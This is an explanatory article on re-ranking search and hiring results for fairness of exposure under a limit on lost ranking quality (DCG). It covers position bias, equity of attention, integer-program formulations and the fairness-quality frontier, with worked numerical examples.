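# Re-ranking for fairness under a limit on lost ranking quality: integer programs and the fairness-quality trade-off

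## Why re-rank for fairness, and what does it cost in quality?

Job boards, search engines and online marketplaces usually order their results by relevance score, a model's estimate of how well each item or person matches a query. People look mostly at the first few results, so two candidates with almost equal scores can receive very unequal attention. Where attention leads to interviews, bookings or sales, their incomes can be very unequal too. Re-ranking for fairness, or post-processing, reorders the finished list to narrow these gaps without changing the model or its scores. This lowers the quality of the ranking for the searcher, because a less relevant result now appears above a more relevant one. Some methods set an explicit limit on this loss before reordering the list.

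Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate the harm with a recruitment service that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. Three men have scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Each score is the proportion of employers who would find that applicant relevant. Ranking by score puts the men in the top three places, although their average relevance is just 0.03 higher than the women's. Singh and Joachims say the women get 30 per cent less attention, but the formula they use, in which attention falls off as 1/log(1 + place), gives about 45 per cent less when summed over the six places. On either figure, the gap in attention is far larger than the gap in relevance.

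Scores of this kind already sort real applicants. The hiring software company Eightfold uses AI to rate a candidate's fit for a job from zero to five, which is undisputed (Fortune, 2026). A lawsuit against the company, *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest before a human sees them. Eightfold says the suit is without merit. Small score gaps may also be noise, because scores varied when Privacy International submitted identical CVs to two recruitment platforms in early 2026 (*Humanless Resources?*).

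### Position bias and attention

Position bias is searchers' tendency to look mostly at the top results, whatever they are. Click counts alone cannot establish it, because the top results are usually better. Moving the same result to a different position can. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), a press release on its fine against Google for favouring its own shopping service, reports both kinds of evidence. The first ordinary search result received about 35 per cent of clicks, the ten results on the first page together received about 95 per cent, and the first result on page two received about 1 per cent. Moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

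Thumbtack, a marketplace for local tradespeople, ran a more careful test, described in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022). In up to half of its searches, the company randomly swapped one pair of professionals, nearly always neighbours in the list. It then compared the contacts professionals received in each of the two places, which separated the effect of position from the quality of the professional. Position bias was large, falling steeply over the first few places and then nearly levelling off. It was smaller than Thumbtack's earlier estimates from ordinary search logs, which had included some of the effect of better matching. Demsyn-Jones also warns that if a ranking model learns from past contact rates without correcting for position, whoever is already at the top collects more contacts and stays there.

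Attention, or exposure, is the share of searchers' notice that a result gets from its position in the ranking. In the simple model that Thumbtack adopted, the probability that a customer contacts a professional is the probability that the customer examines the professional's position multiplied by the probability that the professional is relevant. Each position therefore has a fixed weight, regardless of who fills it.

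The weights depend on the display and on who is searching. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (Haldar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that shuffling the top listings made no difference to bookings when guests saw them as pins on a map, which has no first place. Software that shops on a user's behalf also has position biases. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) randomised the positions of eight products in a grid of two rows and found that three AI models all chose more often from the top row. But GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned to the right. An update to the Gemini model had switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) likewise found that AI shoppers choose the first of two options too often. A platform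 that wants to share out attention fairly must first measure how its own visitors, both people and AI agents, distribute it.

### What a reordering costs

Sorting by relevance is the right policy if only the searcher's benefit matters. Haldar and colleagues write the probability that a search ends in a booking as a sum over positions in the ranking, where each term is the attention a position gets multiplied by the booking probability of the listing there. The sum is largest when the most bookable listing gets the most attention, the second most bookable gets the next most, and so on, and any other order lowers it.

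Discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, measures ranking quality on the same principle. Each result contributes a gain that depends on its relevance, and a logarithmic discount shrinks the contribution of lower places:

DCG = Σ gain(i) / log₂(i + 1), where i is the place in the list.

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) multiplies each result's gain by a weight that falls with position, from 1 in first place to 0.63 in second, 0.50 in third and 0.43 in fourth. To measure the quality lost by reordering, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, divide the DCG of the new list by the DCG of the original. This ratio is 1 if the order is unchanged or if only results with equal scores have swapped places. Because the original ranking is treated as ideal, the ratio measures loss according to the system's own scores, not whether those scores were right.

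In a small example, candidates A, B and C have relevance scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first place in the list receives 0.6 of all attention, the second 0.3 and the third 0.1. With relevance as the gain, the original order A-B-C has a DCG of 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.50, or about 0.746, and a quality ratio of 1. Swapping A and B gives a DCG of 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.50, or about 0.727, and a ratio of about 0.975. The swap lowers DCG by about 2.5 per cent and doubles B's attention from 0.3 to 0.6.

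That 2.5 per cent depends on the choice of gain and discount. Biega and colleagues use 2 to the power of the relevance score, minus 1, as the gain, which would make the ratio 0.972; the difference is slight for scores between 0 and 1. The discount matters more. DCG's logarithmic discount is flatter than the attention weights in the example, and if the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 were also used as the discount, the same swap would reduce quality by about 4 per cent. A platform whose visitors hardly look past the first result may therefore be losing more quality than it measures with DCG.

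The loss in quality also depends on how close the scores are. In Singh and Joachims's example, moving all three women above all three men would reverse the gap in attention and lower DCG by only about 1.1 per cent, again with relevance as the gain. The original ranking is hardest to defend when candidates are nearly equal, which is also when reordering them loses the least quality.

There is little evidence on how a percentage loss in DCG affects a business. Haldar and colleagues report that randomly shuffling the top results of Airbnb's ordinary list searches can reduce bookings by 8 per cent while lowering normalised DCG (DCG as a fraction of its best possible value) by as much as 5 per cent. This suggests that a loss of a few per cent is worth taking seriously, though a random shuffle is much cruder than a re-ranker that chooses its swaps, and the relationship between DCG and bookings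 may differ on other platforms. Thumbtack's single swaps, a milder change, reduced the share of visitors who contacted anyone by 0.47 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Equity of attention

Judging whether a ranking is unfair requires a standard for how much attention each candidate should get. Biega and colleagues propose equity of attention, which means that each candidate should get attention in proportion to their relevance. They borrow proportionality from research on distributive justice and treat the relevance score as the best available proxy for what a candidate deserves. If a platform distrusts its scores or has none, as with a list of election candidates, they suggest giving everyone equal attention, which is the special case where all relevance scores are the same.

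In the three-candidate example, the relevance scores add up to 1, as do the attention weights, so equity would give A 0.40 of the attention, B 0.35 and C 0.25. The three positions receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so no ordering can produce these shares. Under the order A-B-C, A receives 1.5 units of attention per unit of relevance and C receives 0.4.

Reordering a single list does not help here, because the gaps between attention and relevance add up to 0.40 under A-B-C and to 0.50 or more under each of the other five orders. Putting B first, for example, replaces B's shortfall with a larger surplus. The same mismatch arises wherever attention falls faster than relevance, and Biega and colleagues conclude that a single ranking is unlikely ever to satisfy their definition.

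Their answer is amortised fairness, which judges the totals over a series of rankings. A candidate who gets too little attention in one list can have a higher place in a later one. Suppose the same query arrives four times:

| Query | Order shown | Attention to A | Attention to B | Attention to C | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-C-B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.982 |
| 2 | A-C-B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.982 |
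| 3 | B-A-C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.975 |
| 4 | B-C-A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.949 |
| Total | | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | |

Over four queries the accumulated relevance of A, B and C is 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0, so the totals match exactly, and C receives its full share without ever coming first. DCG falls by about 2.8 per cent on average and by 5.1 per cent in the worst single list.

The example is simpler than practice because the same three candidates return every time and the whole series is known in advance. A real platform handles one query at a time and does not know who will appear in the next. When Biega and colleagues tried their method on a question-and-answer site where each author appeared in relatively few rankings, they found that attention took longer to even out. Delay matters more in some markets than in others. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fair ranking*, a critical review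 of the field, that job candidates need to be seen before the vacancy is filled, so compensation in next month's searches helps them little.

### Individuals and groups

Equity of attention is a form of individual fairness, the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. Much work on fair ranking instead uses group fairness, which compares categories of people, such as women and men. Some methods require a minimum share of a protected group among the results down to each position in the list. According to *hyperFA\*IR* (2025), one such method, FA\*IR, adjusts a ranking only if it fails a statistical test of fairness. The older definitions of group fairness come from yes-or-no decisions, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) observes that they do not fully carry over to hiring software that returns an ordered shortlist.

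Biega and colleagues argue that their individual standard, equity of attention, implies a group standard. If each person's attention is the same multiple of their relevance, then each group's total attention is that same multiple of its total relevance. The reasoning is sound, but groups get attention in proportion to their scores rather than equal attention. If the model underrates women, they will therefore get less attention than their true relevance warrants.

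Fairness between groups does not imply fairness between individual items. If A and C form one group and B forms another, then under A-B-C the first group has 0.7 of the attention and 0.65 of the relevance. That looks close to fair, but A gets nearly four times as much attention per unit of relevance as C. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in recommender systems, though they measured how well the systems served their users, not how they treated the ranked items. In one test on film recommendations, a standard inequality index (0 is perfect equality) was 0.13 between groups of users and 0.71 between individual users.

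### Setting the loss first

Developers can make rankings fairer by changing the training data, changing the model, or re-ranking its output. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) notes that an unbiased training set is complex to build and that trying to build one can result in reverse discrimination. Changing the model lets fairness affect the scores themselves. Re-ranking changes only the order of the output, so it requires no retraining and works with whatever model is already running. However, a re-ranker can only rearrange the candidates it receives, and *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) finds that post-processing is flexible but constrained by those candidates' quality, diversity and scores.

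A platform that re-ranks for fairness can either limit unfairness and look for the best ranking within that limit, or limit the loss of quality and look for the fairest ranking. Biega and colleagues take the second approach because they consider measures of ranking quality easier to interpret than measures of unfairness. A product manager can roughly judge how much a 5 per cent loss of DCG matters, but would struggle to judge an unfairness score of 0.40.

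The limit is a quality threshold, θ, the lowest quality ratio a reordered list may have. The loss budget is 1 − θ. All four lists in the table are allowed when θ is 0.94, but raising it to 0.95 excludes B-C-A, whose ratio is 0.949. For each query, an integer program then selects one of the allowed lists to bring accumulated attention as close as possible to accumulated relevance.

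## How does the integer program work?

An integer linear program is a problem of choosing values for variables to minimize or maximize a weighted sum of them. Other weighted sums of the variables must stay within fixed limits, and some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software called a solver finds the best values. Biega and colleagues expressed fair re-ranking as an integer linear program and solved it with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

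The integer program's variables describe the new order. For each candidate i and each position j, X(i, j) is 1 if candidate i goes in position j and 0 if not. Three candidates need nine variables, and 100 candidates need 10,000. With candidates A, B and C, the order B-A-C sets X(B, 1), X(A, 2) and X(C, 3) to 1 and the other six variables to 0.

Without further rules, a solver could put B in two positions at once or leave third place empty. Two sets of constraints prevent this:

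Σᵢ X(i, j) = 1 for every position j (each position holds one candidate)

Σⱼ X(i, j) = 1 for every candidate i (each candidate has one position)

The solutions that satisfy these constraints are exactly the complete orderings of the candidates. The rest of the program defines which orderings are good enough for the searcher and which of those is fairest.

### The objective

Before each query, the system has running totals of the attention and relevance each candidate has accumulated. A candidate's balance, b(i), is their total attention minus their total relevance, and it starts at zero. A positive balance means that the candidate has had more attention than their relevance warrants, and a negative balance means they have had less.

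Putting candidate i in position j adds that position's attention, w(j), to the candidate's total attention. The query also adds the candidate's relevance score, r(i), to their total relevance, wherever they appear. The size of the new balance, ignoring its sign, is the cost of that placement:

cost(i, j) = |b(i) + w(j) − r(i)|

The program minimises the sum of these costs over the placements that it makes:

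minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cost(i, j) × X(i, j)

This sum is the unfairness score after the current query.

The objective is linear because its absolute values, which would normally make it non-linear, contain no variables. The balances come from past rankings, the attention weights from a model of how people look at the page, and the relevance scores from the ranking model. The system can therefore calculate the coefficient of every X(i, j) before the solver starts. Each candidate has exactly one X(i, j) equal to 1, so exactly one coefficient per candidate enters the sum.

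The method works only if the variables are whole numbers. Suppose a solver could put a candidate with a relevance of 0.40 half in first place, which brings 0.6 of the attention, and half in second place, which brings 0.3. The gaps between attention and relevance in the two places are 0.20 and 0.10, so the program would apply their average, 0.15, as the penalty. But the candidate's average attention would be 0.45, just 0.05 above their relevance. For this reason, methods that choose between orderings at random need a different objective.

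Attention and relevance also need a common scale, so both sum to 1 across the candidates in each ranking. In *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking*, Sun, Pentyala and colleagues (2023) do this for relevance by subtracting the lowest possible score, dividing by the range of possible scores, and then dividing by the total. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of 5, 4 and 3 become 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and then shares of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. Dividing the raw ratings by their total would instead give 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. The choice of zero point changes how much attention each candidate deserves, and the principle of equity does not determine which zero point to use. Biega and colleagues rescale ratings linearly but note that a platform with better knowledge of how its scores relate to merit could use another conversion.

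Each query adds one unit of attention and one unit of relevance across the candidates, so their balances always sum to zero and the total surplus equals the total shortfall. An unfairness score of 0.40 therefore means that some candidates have together received 0.20 units of attention more than their share, which is a fifth of the attention from one query.

The balance is the only part of a candidate's history that the program uses. Sun and colleagues use this to protect searchers' privacy. Several servers hold the running totals in a form that none of them can read alone. They send each user's device only the balances, with random noise added, and the device solves the program itself. The users' relevance scores never reach a central server in readable form.

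The same bookkeeping also works when the population changes. A newcomer starts with a balance of zero, so Biega and colleagues expect newcomers to fall between candidates who have had too little attention and those who have had too much. A platform can also keep one balance for each brand or company by adding up the attention and relevance of all the products it sells under that name. Larger companies would then receive more exposure in total, and Biega and colleagues consider whether that is fair to be a policy question.

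### The quality constraint

The remaining constraint puts a floor under the quality of the new list:

Σᵢ Σⱼ [gain(i) / log₂(j + 1)] × X(i, j) ≥ θ × DCG of the original list

The left-hand side is the DCG of the new order. Like the objective, it is linear because each candidate's gain and each position's discount are known numbers, and the variables only determine which gain goes with which discount. The original order has the highest possible DCG, so it satisfies the constraint for any value of θ. The program therefore has at least one solution as long as it includes every candidate.

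The sum over positions runs from 1 to k, where k is the number of top positions whose quality the platform wants to protect. Reordering candidates below position k does not change the quality ratio, even if people who look that far down would see a worse list. Biega and colleagues match k to their attention model. In one version, all attention goes to the first result, as on services such as Uber that offer one match by default, so k is 1. In the other, attention halves with each position down to the fifth (about 0.52, 0.26, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03) and is zero after that, so k is 5.

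### Round one of the example

The three-candidate example shows the whole calculation. A, B and C have relevance scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the three positions bring 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the attention. In the first round every balance is zero, so the cost of a placement is simply the difference between the position's attention and the candidate's relevance:

| Candidate | Cost in first place | Cost in second place | Cost in third place |
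|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

An ordering takes one number from each row and one from each column. A-B-C has the lowest total, 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40, so the program returns the input list unchanged.

This result holds for any numbers, not just those in the example. A theorem in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) shows that, for any two items in a single ranking, putting the more relevant one nearer the top gives an unfairness score no higher than the reverse order does. When all balances are zero, ranking by relevance is therefore already as fair as a single list can be by this measure. The quality threshold then makes no difference, and re-ranking becomes useful only once imbalances have built up.

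After round one, A has received 0.6 units of attention for 0.40 of relevance, a surplus of 0.20. B has received 0.3 for 0.35, a deficit of 0.05. C has received 0.1 for 0.25, a deficit of 0.15.

### Round two

The same query arrives again, and each candidate earns another helping of relevance. A's surplus of 0.20 covers half of its new 0.40, so A needs only 0.20 of the attention in this round to break even. B needs 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40, and C needs 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The costs are the distances between these needs and what the positions provide:

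| Candidate | Needed to break even | Cost in first place | Cost in second place | Cost in third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Adding up the costs for each of the six possible orders gives:

| Order | A's cost | B's cost | C's cost | Unfairness score | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1 |
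| A-C-B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.982 |
| B-A-C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.975 |
| B-C-A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.949 |
| C-A-B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.908 |
| C-B-A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.899 |

At θ = 1, only A-B-C satisfies the quality constraint, and the unfairness score doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. At θ = 0.97, A-C-B and B-A-C also satisfy it, and the program selects B-A-C, with a score of 0.60. At θ = 0.94, B-C-A does too, and selecting it lowers the score to 0.40. The quality ratios would be slightly lower with the gain that Biega and colleagues use, but the program would make the same selections.

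After B-C-A, B has a surplus of 0.20, and A and C have deficits of 0.10 each. The score is the same as after round one, but the surplus has moved from A to B.

The table also shows a weakness in the formulation. B-C-A and C-B-A have the same unfairness score, but B-C-A is clearly better for the searcher. At θ = 0.85 both orders pass, and the solver may return either one because the objective ignores quality above the threshold. A platform could avoid losing quality needlessly by solving the program twice, first for the lowest unfairness score and then for the highest DCG among the orders that achieve it.

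### The two extreme thresholds

Setting θ to 1 rules out any loss of quality, but the program can still reorder candidates with equal relevance scores, putting those with larger shortfalls first. No two candidates are tied in the example, so the order stays the same. On a site where many listings share the top rating, reordering ties can remove a good deal of unfairness without lowering measured quality.

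Setting θ to 0 permits any order, so the program can be solved by sorting the candidates by how much attention they need to break even, neediest first. The reasoning is the same as in round one, with the break-even amounts in place of the relevance scores. In round two, B and C need 0.40 each and A needs 0.20, so B and C take the first two places in either order and A comes last. Biega and colleagues compare their program with this sort, among other methods, and expect the sort to behave much like the program at θ = 0.

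The quality constraint makes an integer program necessary. Without the constraint, a sort would be enough, but the sort can put someone at the top who is barely relevant to the current search. For example, on a site that lists health professionals, a dentist with a large deficit from earlier searches could come first in a search for opticians.

### Knowing the queries in advance

Biega and colleagues describe an online and an offline version of the problem. In the online version, worked through above, the system re-ranks each list as its query arrives, without knowing what will come next. In the offline version, the system knows the whole series of queries and chooses all the lists together to minimise the unfairness score at the end of the series.

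The offline problem is harder to write as a linear program. A candidate's final balance depends on positions in several lists at once, so the absolute values contain variables and the system cannot calculate them beforehand. A standard device gets round this. It adds a variable e(i) for each candidate, with two constraints:

e(i) ≥ total attention − total relevance

e(i) ≥ total relevance − total attention

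The program minimises the sum of the e(i). At the minimum, each e(i) equals the larger of the two right-hand sides, which is the absolute value of the balance. The main drawback is the program's size, because every list needs its own position variables. Four lists of three candidates need 36 variables, and the number of possible combinations of orders rises from six for one list to 1,296 for four.

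Knowing the later queries in advance can lower the final unfairness. The four-query series shown earlier (A-C-B, A-C-B, B-A-C, B-C-A) solves the offline problem at θ = 0.94, with a final unfairness score of zero. On the same queries and at the same threshold, the online program returns A-B-C, B-C-A and A-C-B, followed by either B-A-C or B-C-A. Its scores after each round are 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. It ends with a higher score because it picks the best ranking for each round without accounting for later rounds.

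However, the offline plan is fair only if the forecast searches arrive. If the searches stopped after three queries, the offline series would have an unfairness score of 0.60, compared with 0.20 for the online program, which does not plan ahead.

The quality threshold in the offline version can also apply either to each list separately or to the average over the series. Biega and colleagues apply it to each list and mention a limit on the average loss as an alternative. The four lists in the offline plan have an average quality ratio of 0.972, so they would meet an average threshold of 0.97, but B-C-A would fail if the same threshold applied to each list. An average threshold lets the program choose from more combinations of rankings, but some searchers then receive noticeably worse results than others.

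Live services mostly have to work online. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Attention Market* that offline methods generally perform better because they optimise over all users together, but are too slow for systems that must respond at once. The advantage of offline methods may be small in practice. In *What's in a Query*, Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches and found that, on three of their four datasets, online re-ranking did about as well as offline or slightly worse. They suggest optimising offline over whichever queries a platform knows in advance.

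*FARA* (2023) describes a method between the two. It plans a batch of future rankings for the same query by estimating how much additional attention each item should receive over the batch. This suits popular queries that a platform can expect to see many times, but it is less useful for rare queries, which may never be repeated.

### Minimising the worst gap

Biega and colleagues acknowledge that their unfairness score does not reflect how unfairness is distributed among individuals. The score adds up everyone's gaps, so many small gaps can produce the same total as one large gap. Balagopalan and colleagues, including Biega, propose an alternative, DistFaiR (distribution-aware fairness in ranking), which minimizes the largest individual gap.

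The constraints are nearly the same. Each candidate still has one position, each position has one candidate, and the DCG of the new list must be at least θ times that of the original. DistFaiR uses the relevance score itself as the gain in DCG, which makes little difference to the quality ratio.

To express the new objective, Balagopalan and colleagues add one variable, z, which must be at least as large as every candidate's gap. In its simplest form, the program is:

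minimise z

subject to z ≥ Σⱼ cost(i, j) × X(i, j) for every candidate i

The coefficients are the same fixed numbers as before, so the program is still linear. The solver can lower z only by reducing the largest gap.

The change makes no difference to the three-candidate example. Balances sum to zero, so with three candidates the largest gap is always half of the total, and an order that minimises one also minimises the other. With four candidates, the two objectives can lead to different orders.

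Suppose that four positions bring 0.40, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.12 of the attention. Candidates D, E, F and G have relevance scores of 0.34, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.16. Earlier rankings have left D with a surplus of 0.06, E with a deficit of 0.11, F with a surplus of 0.21 and G with a deficit of 0.16. To break even in this round, D needs 0.28 of the attention, E needs 0.40, F needs none and G needs 0.32. Four of the possible orders are enough to show the conflict:

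| Order | D's balance | E's balance | F's balance | G's balance | Sum of gaps | Largest gap | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-E-F-G | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1 |
| E-D-F-G | 0 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.974 |
| D-E-G-F | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.995 |
| E-D-G-F | 0 | 0 | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.969 |

The last order is the fairest on both measures, but it narrowly fails the quality constraint at θ = 0.97. The constraint allows swapping D and E or swapping F and G, but not both. Minimising the sum gives E-D-F-G, which makes D and E exactly even, but G remains 0.20 short. Minimising the largest gap gives D-E-G-F, which reduces G's shortfall to 0.12. This second list is less fair by the sum, 0.48 against 0.40, because swapping D and E reduces the sum more than swapping F and G does.

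Minimising the sum of the gaps and minimising the largest gap conflict only when the quality constraint rules out the fairest order. Without that constraint, sorting candidates by how much they need to break even minimises both. The choice of objective therefore matters most on platforms that allow little loss of ranking quality, where it determines which candidates the program helps first.

Minimising only the largest gap has drawbacks too. Because the gap is an absolute value, the candidate with the largest gap may have too much attention rather than too little. After round one of the three-candidate example, the largest gap is A's surplus of 0.20, not C's deficit of 0.15. Also, if the candidate with the largest gap does not appear in the current search, or cannot move without breaking the quality constraint, no reordering will lower z, and reducing other candidates' gaps does not improve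 the objective. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore minimise the largest gap among the top candidates in the current list, so that re-ranking continues even when the largest gap overall cannot be reduced.

Healy (2024), in *CO\*IR*, uses another measure of inequality between individuals. It divides each candidate's accumulated attention by their relevance and takes the difference between the highest and lowest results. Healy calls this equivalent to the sum of gaps. Both measures are lowest when every candidate's attention is exactly proportional to their relevance, but they can differ otherwise. In round two of the three-candidate example, B-C-A and C-B-A have the same sum of gaps, but Healy's measure is 0.97 for B-C-A and 1.09 for C-B-A. Dividing by relevance gives a surplus of 0.20 more weight when it goes to C, whose relevance is lower than B's.

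A limit on the largest individual gap also limits unfairness between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues define a group's attention and relevance as the averages over its members, and prove that the largest gap for any group cannot exceed the largest gap for any individual. For the simple measure used here, this follows because an average is never further from zero than the most extreme value in it. The guarantee is loose, because the gap between groups can still grow after re-ranking as long as it does not exceed the individual maximum.

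### Totals or patterns of attention

As the "distribution" in its name suggests, DistFaiR also considers how a candidate's attention is spread. Two candidates can receive the same total attention, one through steady moderate exposure and the other through a single appearance at the top. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that matching totals is not enough, and they offer three ways to measure a candidate's gap. The first and simplest is the difference in totals used so far. The second adds a comparison of how widely attention and relevance vary. The third is the Wasserstein distance, which here means sorting a candidate's attention values and relevance scores into two lists, each from smallest to largest, and averaging the differences between them.

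The Wasserstein version can work against amortised fairness. In the four-query series that gave A, B and C exactly the right totals, B received 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 of the attention, against a relevance of 0.35 each time. Each value is 0.25 away from 0.35, so B's distance is 0.25, the largest of the three. Showing A-B-C four times would be fairer by this measure, even though it would not give A, B and C their exact shares, because the largest distance would be A's, at 0.20.

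When the same query is repeated, a candidate's relevance score stays the same, but any single position gives the candidate too much or too little attention. The Wasserstein distance counts each of these mismatches, and a later one cannot cancel an earlier one. It is better suited to a series of varied queries, in which a candidate's relevance also rises and falls. A platform where the same search recurs many times, and where candidates care mainly about their total exposure, has good reason to use the difference between total attention and total relevance instead.

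## What does the quality threshold control?

Minimising unfairness subject to a quality threshold is an application of the ε-constraint method, a standard technique for problems with competing aims. The method optimises one aim and sets a bound, ε (epsilon), on each of the others. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of engineering design, states it for any number of costs. With two costs, f₁ and f₂, it is:

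minimise f₁(x) subject to f₂(x) ≤ ε

In fair re-ranking, x is an ordering, f₁ is its unfairness score and f₂ is its loss of quality. The bound ε is therefore the largest loss of quality allowed, 1 − θ. Each value of θ gives one compromise, and solving the program for many values traces the fairness-quality frontier, the set of outcomes where neither fairness nor quality can improve without making the other worse.

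*Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) points out that too strict a bound leaves the problem with no solution. A quality threshold avoids this because the original order always meets it. A bound can also be so loose that it excludes nothing, and with DCG this can happen at values of θ that seem strict.

### A frontier made of steps

In round two of the three-candidate example, three of the six orders are on the frontier: A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A. Each of the other three has the same unfairness score as one of these but a lower quality ratio. The threshold determines which of the three the program returns:

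| Threshold θ | Order returned | Unfairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.975 | A-B-C | 0.80 |
| Above 0.949, up to 0.975 | B-A-C | 0.60 |
| 0.949 or lower | B-C-A | 0.40 |

Lowering θ reduces unfairness in steps, because the program chooses from a finite set of orderings. Lowering θ from 0.97 to 0.95 has no effect, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.94 cuts the unfairness score by a third, and lowering it further has no effect. The steps are usually smaller for longer lists, since even ten candidates have about 3.6 million possible orders.

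A platform can find every step without guessing at values of θ. *A multi-objective mixed integer linear programming model for supply chain planning* (2024) describes the procedure for a scheduling problem. It solves the program with no bound, tightens the bound to just beyond the solution found, and repeats until no solution remains. In round two, the procedure finds B-C-A, then B-A-C, then A-B-C, and stops because no order has a ratio above 1. Each step also needs a second solve to find the order with the highest DCG when several tie on fairness, as B-C-A and C-B-A do.

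For larger problems, the same study instead uses a grid of 11 evenly spaced bounds, which takes less computation but can miss steps. For example, trying only θ = 1 and θ = 0.90 in round two would miss B-A-C.

### Lower thresholds over a series of rankings

Lowering θ cannot worsen the best unfairness score available in a single round or in the offline program, because every order that met the old threshold also meets the new one. In the online program, however, a lower threshold may lead to a different list that leaves balances that are harder to correct later.

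The three-candidate example shows this if the same query arrives seven times and the program breaks ties in favour of the higher DCG:

| Round | Order at θ = 0.94 | Unfairness score | Order at θ = 0.90 | Unfairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-B-C | 0.40 | A-B-C | 0.40 |
| 2 | B-C-A | 0.40 | B-C-A | 0.40 |
| 3 | A-C-B | 0.20 | A-C-B | 0.20 |
| 4 | B-A-C | 0.40 | B-A-C | 0.40 |
| 5 | A-C-B | 0.40 | C-A-B | 0.30 |
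| 6 | B-C-A | 0.40 | A-B-C | 0.20 |
| 7 | A-C-B | 0.20 | B-A-C | 0.30 |

In round five, the lower threshold allows the ranking C-A-B, which has a quality ratio of 0.908, and unfairness is lower than under the higher threshold for two rounds. By round seven, unfairness is higher, at 0.30 against 0.20 under the higher threshold. Searchers have also had slightly worse lists, with an average quality ratio of 0.970 against 0.974.

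The reversal depends on when the series stops. The unfairness score averaged over all seven rounds is 0.31 at θ = 0.90 and 0.34 at θ = 0.94, so the lower threshold is still fairer on average. A platform that compares thresholds should therefore look at many rounds, not just the last one.

### Weighting the two aims

The main alternative to a threshold is a weighted sum, which combines both aims in a single objective:

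minimise unfairness score + λ × (1 − quality ratio)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much lost quality counts relative to unfairness. At λ = 10, a loss of 1 per cent in quality counts as much as 0.10 on the unfairness score.

A weighted sum cannot reach every point on a staircase frontier. Suppose a platform can choose between three orderings, P, Q and R:

| Ordering | Quality ratio | Unfairness score | Weighted sum |
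|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.96 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.04λ |
| R | 0.94 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.06λ |

All three are on the frontier, but Q has a lower weighted sum than P only if λ is below 2.5, and a lower one than R only if λ is above 15. No λ meets both conditions, so minimizing the weighted sum always selects P or R, switching between them at a λ of about 6.7. With θ = 0.95, the threshold excludes R, and the program selects Q.

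*ParetoChat* (2026) calls points like Q unsupported, meaning that no weighted sum selects them. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that they may be the majority of efficient solutions when the variables are whole numbers. The ε-constraint method finds both supported and unsupported points, as *A Multi-objective Perspective on the Cable-Trench Problem* (2023) explains.

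Even where a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. In round two of the three-candidate example, the weighted sum selects B-A-C only if λ is between about 7.6 and 8.1, while any θ from 0.95 to 0.975 selects the same order.

A weighted sum is sometimes right to skip Q. Moving from P to Q gives up 4 per cent of quality to reduce unfairness by 0.1, while giving up another 2 per cent to reach R reduces it by a further 0.3. If the platform can accept R's loss of quality, R is the better choice. The threshold is the better tool when the limit on lost quality is firm, but it ignores how much fairness is gained for the quality lost within that limit. If the fairest ordering allowed at θ = 0.95 has a ratio of 0.951 and is only 0.001 fairer than the original, the program will choose it and give up nearly 5 per cent of quality.

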